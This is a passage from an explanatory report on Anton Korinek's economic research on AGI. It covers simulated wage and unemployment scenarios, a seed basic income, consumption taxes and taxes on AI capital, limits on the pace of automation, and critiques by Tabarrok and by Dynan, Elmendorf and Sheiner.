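| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is 32% larger than it would be without AI, and workers receive 45% of it. Their total income equals about 60% of the economy's size without AI (0.45 × 1.32), which is almost what they would earn without AI. Nearly all of the gain therefore goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31% less, and workers in other jobs together gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose.

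Wages hold up much better than in the 2024 simulations, where they collapse after only three years if AGI arrives in five. The extent of automation explains this more than the short horizon does. In the 2024 model, wages collapse once machines have taken over a little more than half of the work that people did at the start. In the extreme scenario of 2026, machines take over 27% of it. All physical work stays with people, and displaced office workers can move into it. The authors stop at 2030 largely because they leave out rapid progress in robotics.

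The 2026 model also allows for unemployment, whereas in the 2024 model everyone keeps working and only wages adjust. Cognitive wages adjust slowly in the 2026 model, so some people lose their jobs. If wages adjusted immediately, only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed in the extreme scenario, but cognitive wages would be 42% lower than without AI.

Wages still depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. The authors assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the rental price of capital, which makes the average wage in the extreme scenario 10% higher than it would be without AI. If the capital stock grows by only 1% instead, the average wage is 9% lower than without AI.

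New work, the basis of Autor's case, would also make a large difference in the extreme scenario, which assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people. If AI created one new task for every two it automated, the ratio in recent decades, the paper's formulas would put labor's share of national income at about 55% instead of 45%, assuming that workers can change occupations freely.

Automated research, by contrast, has little effect by 2030, making the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger even in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues consider this figure a likely lower bound because they assume that research spending rises only in line with GDP and omit some of the feedback that produces the explosion in Davidson and colleagues' model.

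Current data don't show which path the economy is on. The authors estimate that in mid-2026 AI affects about 14% of the economy's tasks and is used for a tenth of the work on them, or 1.4% of all work. Its effects on the overall labor market have been muted, and the evidence on starting wages in the most exposed occupations is mixed. These findings fit both the modest scenario and the early stages of the extreme one, because the three paths differ little before 2027.

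## What did he want economic policy to do before AGI arrives?

Korinek thought governments might need new taxes and new ways of supporting people within a few years, or not for decades. Such systems take a long time to build, so he wanted governments to plan for several futures and start early on whatever would take longest.

### Planning for several futures

Korinek (2023) submitted *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future* as a written statement to a US Senate forum on November 1. It used the same three scenarios as his magazine essay a month later. He described a "honeymoon period" in which AI was making office workers more productive and few of them had lost their jobs to it, but he warned that this could change abruptly.

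Korinek thought the right policy depended on how AI developed. If it developed as electricity did, education and rules against excessive workplace surveillance would help workers adapt. If AGI arrived, those measures would not be enough, because most people live on their wages. He expected "mass impoverishment" in that case unless governments found other ways to distribute income.

He wanted a commission of AI experts and economists to study how workers would fare in each scenario, how well existing programs would protect them, and how to raise revenue if labor's role declined. He also wanted the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services to write an operational plan within 12 months. The plan would specify who was eligible for new benefits, how to pay and fund them, and how to adjust them as automation advanced.

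In the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Korinek gave similar advice to governments in general. He thought policymakers should avoid betting on one forecast, just as investors spread their money when they face uncertainty. They should test how institutions such as the tax system and the safety net would perform in each scenario, and fix what would fail. Expert teams would keep updating the odds of each scenario by watching AI benchmarks, investment, adoption, and productivity and employment statistics, which are likely to respond last. In the five-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years, so a government that waited for clear evidence in the labor market would have little time to act.

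### A small basic income that can grow

In 2023, Korinek opposed a large universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone without conditions, because the existing safety net directs help to those who need it at lower cost. Paying only the neediest tenth of the population costs a tenth as much as paying everyone the same amount. This advantage would shrink if wages collapsed, because far more people would need help.

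His compromise was a "seed UBI", a token payment to everyone that would put the necessary infrastructure in place. It would grow automatically if one of the AGI scenarios occurred, and the government could also use it to send money after a natural disaster or in a recession. He gave no figure for the first payment and no formula for raising it. Such a formula would be hard to write because it would have to distinguish a lasting fall in the demand for labor from an ordinary downturn.

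Korinek thought a society with AGI could afford much larger payments, because output would grow rapidly as wages collapsed. At the 18% growth rate in the Korinek–Suh simulations, a fixed payment's share of the economy would halve about every four years. In September 2024 Korinek wrote that "a small sliver" of the additional output would be enough to compensate workers, though he acknowledged the politics could be difficult.

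### Eight challenges

That 2024 paper, which he wrote for a conference of the Peterson Institute and the IMF, lists eight challenges: income distribution, education, political stability, macroeconomic policy, competition, intellectual property, the environment and global governance.

Korinek pointed out that social insurance depends on work. People earn pensions over decades of employment, unemployment benefits go to those who had a job, and in many countries health coverage comes through an employer. A collapse in the demand for labor would therefore weaken the safety net just when people needed it. The problem is worse between countries, because no global institution taxes the winners to compensate the losers on a large scale, as a national government can. Poor countries that compete through cheap labor could lose their main advantage, and an American seed UBI would not help them.

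Education paid off in the 20th century because technology raised the demand for skilled workers faster than schools could supply them. AGI would reverse this by lowering the market value of cognitive skills. In the near term, Korinek wanted schools to teach students how to work with AI and when to overrule it. Later, education would prepare people for citizenship and for jobs in which customers want a human. He expected demand for higher education to fall, leaving universities with tenured experts in fields that had lost much of their market value. The hedging he recommended for other policies is hard to apply to education, because a child who started school in 2024 will finish college around 2040 and the three scenarios would require very different preparation.

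AGI threatens political stability because workers would lose both income and purpose while power shifts to whoever controls it. Korinek noted that past economic upheavals had often fed populist or authoritarian movements. This strengthens his case for acting early, because any redistribution would need approval from the democratic institutions he expects AGI to weaken.

He dealt with the other challenges more briefly. Central banks, for example, treat unemployment as a sign of spare capacity, which would make less sense in an economy that relies on machines. Patents might become too generous if AI made inventions cheap. Rapid growth could greatly increase emissions, though AI might help develop cleaner energy. He argued that AI safety needs international funding because everyone benefits from it while only a few bear the cost.

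Korinek had already studied competition in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a September 2023 Brookings paper with Jai Vipra, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They examined large AI models that other firms can adapt to many uses. Such models cost a great deal to train but very little to run. If training costs $100 million and each use costs one cent, the average cost per use is $1.01 at 100 million uses and two cents at 10 billion. The largest producer can therefore undercut smaller ones. Scarce talent, data and computing power add to its advantage, and it may extend its power into the markets where other firms use its model.

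Vipra and Korinek recommended that regulators keep the market open to new firms by preventing predatory pricing and watching for abuses when a model's producer also owns its suppliers or competes with its customers. If only a few producers remain anyway, regulators may need to treat them like public utilities, requiring reasonable prices, quality standards and equal access. The two approaches can conflict, since low regulated prices make the market less attractive to new firms. Vipra and Korinek also acknowledged that competition may push companies to release models sooner and spend less on safety.

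### Should governments slow automation down?

If automating too fast lowers wages, a government could try to slow automation down. Korinek and Suh consider a cap of 9% a year, the rate at which long-run wage growth peaks in their model.

They apply this limit to the scenario in which AGI arrives after 20 years. Automation starts slowly, so the limit makes little difference until year 14. After that, the government reserves for people some tasks that machines could do, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually forgoes almost 100% of what it could have produced. Growth tends toward 18% a year with or without the limit, but the restricted economy approaches that rate more slowly and falls further behind in the meantime.

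Transfers cost far less than such a limit. Once the limit costs 95% of potential output, an unrestricted economy could give workers 6% of its output, which is more than the restricted economy produces in total. The best argument for a limit is political, because wages reach workers without a vote for transfers. Since the limit costs little at first, the result supports a temporary delay better than a permanent one.

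Governments could not use the 9% rate as a target. The best rate would be 4% if A were 0.3 instead of 0.5, and no government can measure the share of atomistic tasks that machines perform.

### Consumption taxes first, taxes on AGI later

In January 2026, shortly after Korinek's fellowship, Brookings published two texts by him and Lee Lockwood, also of the University of Virginia. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) contains the theory, and *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) contains the advice to policymakers.

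About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labor. Payroll taxes bring in 36% of the total and individual income taxes 49%, and roughly four-fifths of individual income taxes fall on wages and retirement income (0.36 + 0.8 × 0.49 ≈ 0.75).

Higher tax rates on labor can't make up for a large fall in the labor share. Korinek and Lockwood show that a labor tax can raise at most s/(1 + εs) of output, where s is the labor share and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to after-tax pay. With ε = 0.5, the maximum falls from 46% of output when the labor share is 60% to less than 10% when the labor share is 10%.

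They divide the future into two stages. In the first, labor earns less and less of national income, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Consumption then becomes the best tax base. A constant consumption tax does not discourage saving, because a household pays the same rate whether it spends its money now or in 20 years. A tax on the normal return to capital, the minimum investors need to invest, discourages saving and so slows growth.

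A consumption tax at rate τ has the same effect as a tax of τ/(1 + τ) on wages and on the wealth people already hold. It therefore reaches the owners of capital, whom a wage tax misses. Replacing all US taxes, which amount to about 25% of GDP, would take a consumption tax of roughly 37.5%, equivalent to a 27% tax on wages and existing wealth. The switch would be hard on retirees who paid income tax when they earned their savings and would pay again when they spent them.

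Consumption taxes are also often regressive, since poorer households spend a larger share of their income. Korinek and Lockwood reply that governments can tax consumption progressively, for example by taxing income minus net savings at graduated rates, and that the revenue can pay for transfers. This answers the objection in principle, but a legislature could easily pass the tax without the transfers.

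They also want heavier taxes on rents, meaning returns above what the owner needs to invest. Land and radio spectrum earn rents, and so would the AI monopolies that Vipra and Korinek feared. Such taxes need not discourage investment, though in practice it is hard to tell a rent from the reward for taking a risk.

Korinek and Lockwood judge five proposed AI taxes by whether they fall on consumers or on productive equipment:

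| Proposed tax | What it falls on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services tax | AI services that consumers buy, such as subscriptions | Suitable in the first stage |
| Token tax | Text and images that AI generates | Suitable in the first stage if business use is exempt |
| Robot services tax | Services such as robot cleaning or delivery | Suitable in the first stage for final consumers |
| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | Mainly for the second stage, on robots that AGI systems own |
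| Compute tax | AI chips and other computing hardware | Mainly for the second stage, on AGI systems |

Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax today to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. They are judging the tax as a way to raise revenue, but taxes can also influence which technologies firms develop. In earlier work with Joseph Stiglitz, Korinek argued that a robot tax could steer firms toward inventions that make workers more valuable. Korinek and Lockwood accept this argument for the period before labor has lost most of its value.

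*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) is even more favorable to AI investment. Under its assumptions, governments should subsidize AI capital and tax traditional capital. In the model, AI raises manual workers' pay relative to cognitive workers' pay, so there is less inequality for taxes to correct. The argument would weaken once robots could do manual work too.

In the second stage, AI systems might run companies by themselves and reinvest almost everything in data centers and power plants. They would pay few wages and produce little for people to consume, so taxes on wages and consumption would raise little. Korinek and Lockwood compare the AI systems' capital to a growing tree that society harvests each year, where taking too much now leaves less to harvest later. In their simplest model, the best annual tax on the capital itself, rather than on its profits, equals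 the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. With a different standard assumption about how people value consumption over time, and capital that earns 20% a year, the rate is about 11%. Both figures assume that the government can collect the tax, which may be difficult if the AI systems are more capable than the tax office.

### From safety nets to ownership

In 2022 and 2023, Korinek wrote mostly about how to get money to people who could no longer earn enough. By 2026, he had turned mostly to where the money would come from and who should own the machines. In the Senate statement, he had already asked how to replace taxes on labor and mentioned universal basic capital, which would give everyone a stake in productive assets. He also kept basic income, since the government in the tax model pays every person the same amount.

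Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments invest in AI companies through sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds). They also favor wider private ownership and "windfall clauses", in which companies promise to share exceptional gains. The returns would be modest if AI stalled and large if it transformed the economy, so public income, like the seed UBI, would grow as the need for it grew.

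The insurance is not free, though, because a fund that buys shares at market prices pays for the gains investors already expect. It earns an unusual profit only if AI exceeds those expectations. Windfall clauses cost taxpayers nothing, but they are voluntary.

Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School, who reviewed the tax paper, thinks public finance may be approaching an innovation as large as the welfare state or the modern income tax. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he notes that governments were sometimes late to make such changes, which supports Korinek's case for starting early.

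### How much redistribution would AI require?

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the task of redistribution may be smaller than a falling labor share suggests. His *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026) starts from the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026, in which workers' total income barely changes although labor's share of income falls. When Tabarrok extended the three scenarios to ten years, only the modest one required a net transfer to keep workers as a group from losing.

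This is consistent with the tax paper, in which Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that labor earnings could rise or fall in absolute terms. They also worry about inequality, which can increase even if no one becomes poorer.

The average also hides large losses. Restoring the total pay of cognitive occupations in the extreme scenario would cost about 9% of GDP. Tabarrok replies that retiring accountants need not retrain and that young people can choose other careers. He also points out that governments have paid large sums before. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain's compensation to slaveowners after abolition was a one-time payment of roughly 5%. Both are well below 9%, so they don't show that governments could manage payments this large.

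Tabarrok would also shift taxes from labor to consumption, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend. If workers account for 45% of consumption, each dollar shifted would cut their taxes by 55 cents. But owners of capital tend to save more of their income, so workers' share of consumption could be well above their 45% share of income. If it were 60%, their taxes would fall by only 40 cents.

Karen Dynan and Douglas Elmendorf of Harvard and Louise Sheiner of Brookings question how much strain AI would put on the federal budget. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, compare four scenarios with official projections, in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% after 30 years:

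| Scenario | Who receives the additional income | Debt after 30 years, compared with the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | Everyone, in proportion to income | Lower by 39% of GDP |
| Faster growth, more inequality | The top fifth | Lower by 49% of GDP |
| The same, with 2% fewer people working | The top fifth | Lower by about 49% of GDP |
| Growth boost twice as large, with 6% fewer people working | Capital owners in the top fifth | Lower by 49% of GDP |

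Debt is lower in all four scenarios, even when capital owners receive the entire gain. But debt in the last scenario would be lower by 94% of GDP if the top fifth earned the additional income from both labor and capital, because the government taxes capital more lightly than labor. This supports Korinek and Lockwood's concern about the tax base.

The improvement is also partly an artifact of how the projections treat spending. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 percentage points come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP, though Congress has usually let much of that spending grow with the economy. The scenarios are also milder than Korinek's. If the labor share starts at 60%, it falls to about 44% after 30 years in the last scenario, roughly the level it reaches in 2030 in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues.

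Like Korinek, Dynan and colleagues favor policies that work in several scenarios, and they list many of the same remedies, including a basic income and public ownership. They are more open to higher taxes on capital in general and give more attention to measures that help people return to work, such as wage insurance, which covers part of the loss when someone takes a lower-paid job.

They also cite a survey of 12,000 Americans in which 67% thought a future without traditional jobs would be mostly bad. When asked how people should get an income in such a future, 39% chose guaranteed public jobs and 31% chose a universal payment. In his Senate statement, Korinek called work "a means to an end". He and Juelfs would tie payments to work only if work brought benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to take a job, such as social contact, a daily routine or greater political stability.
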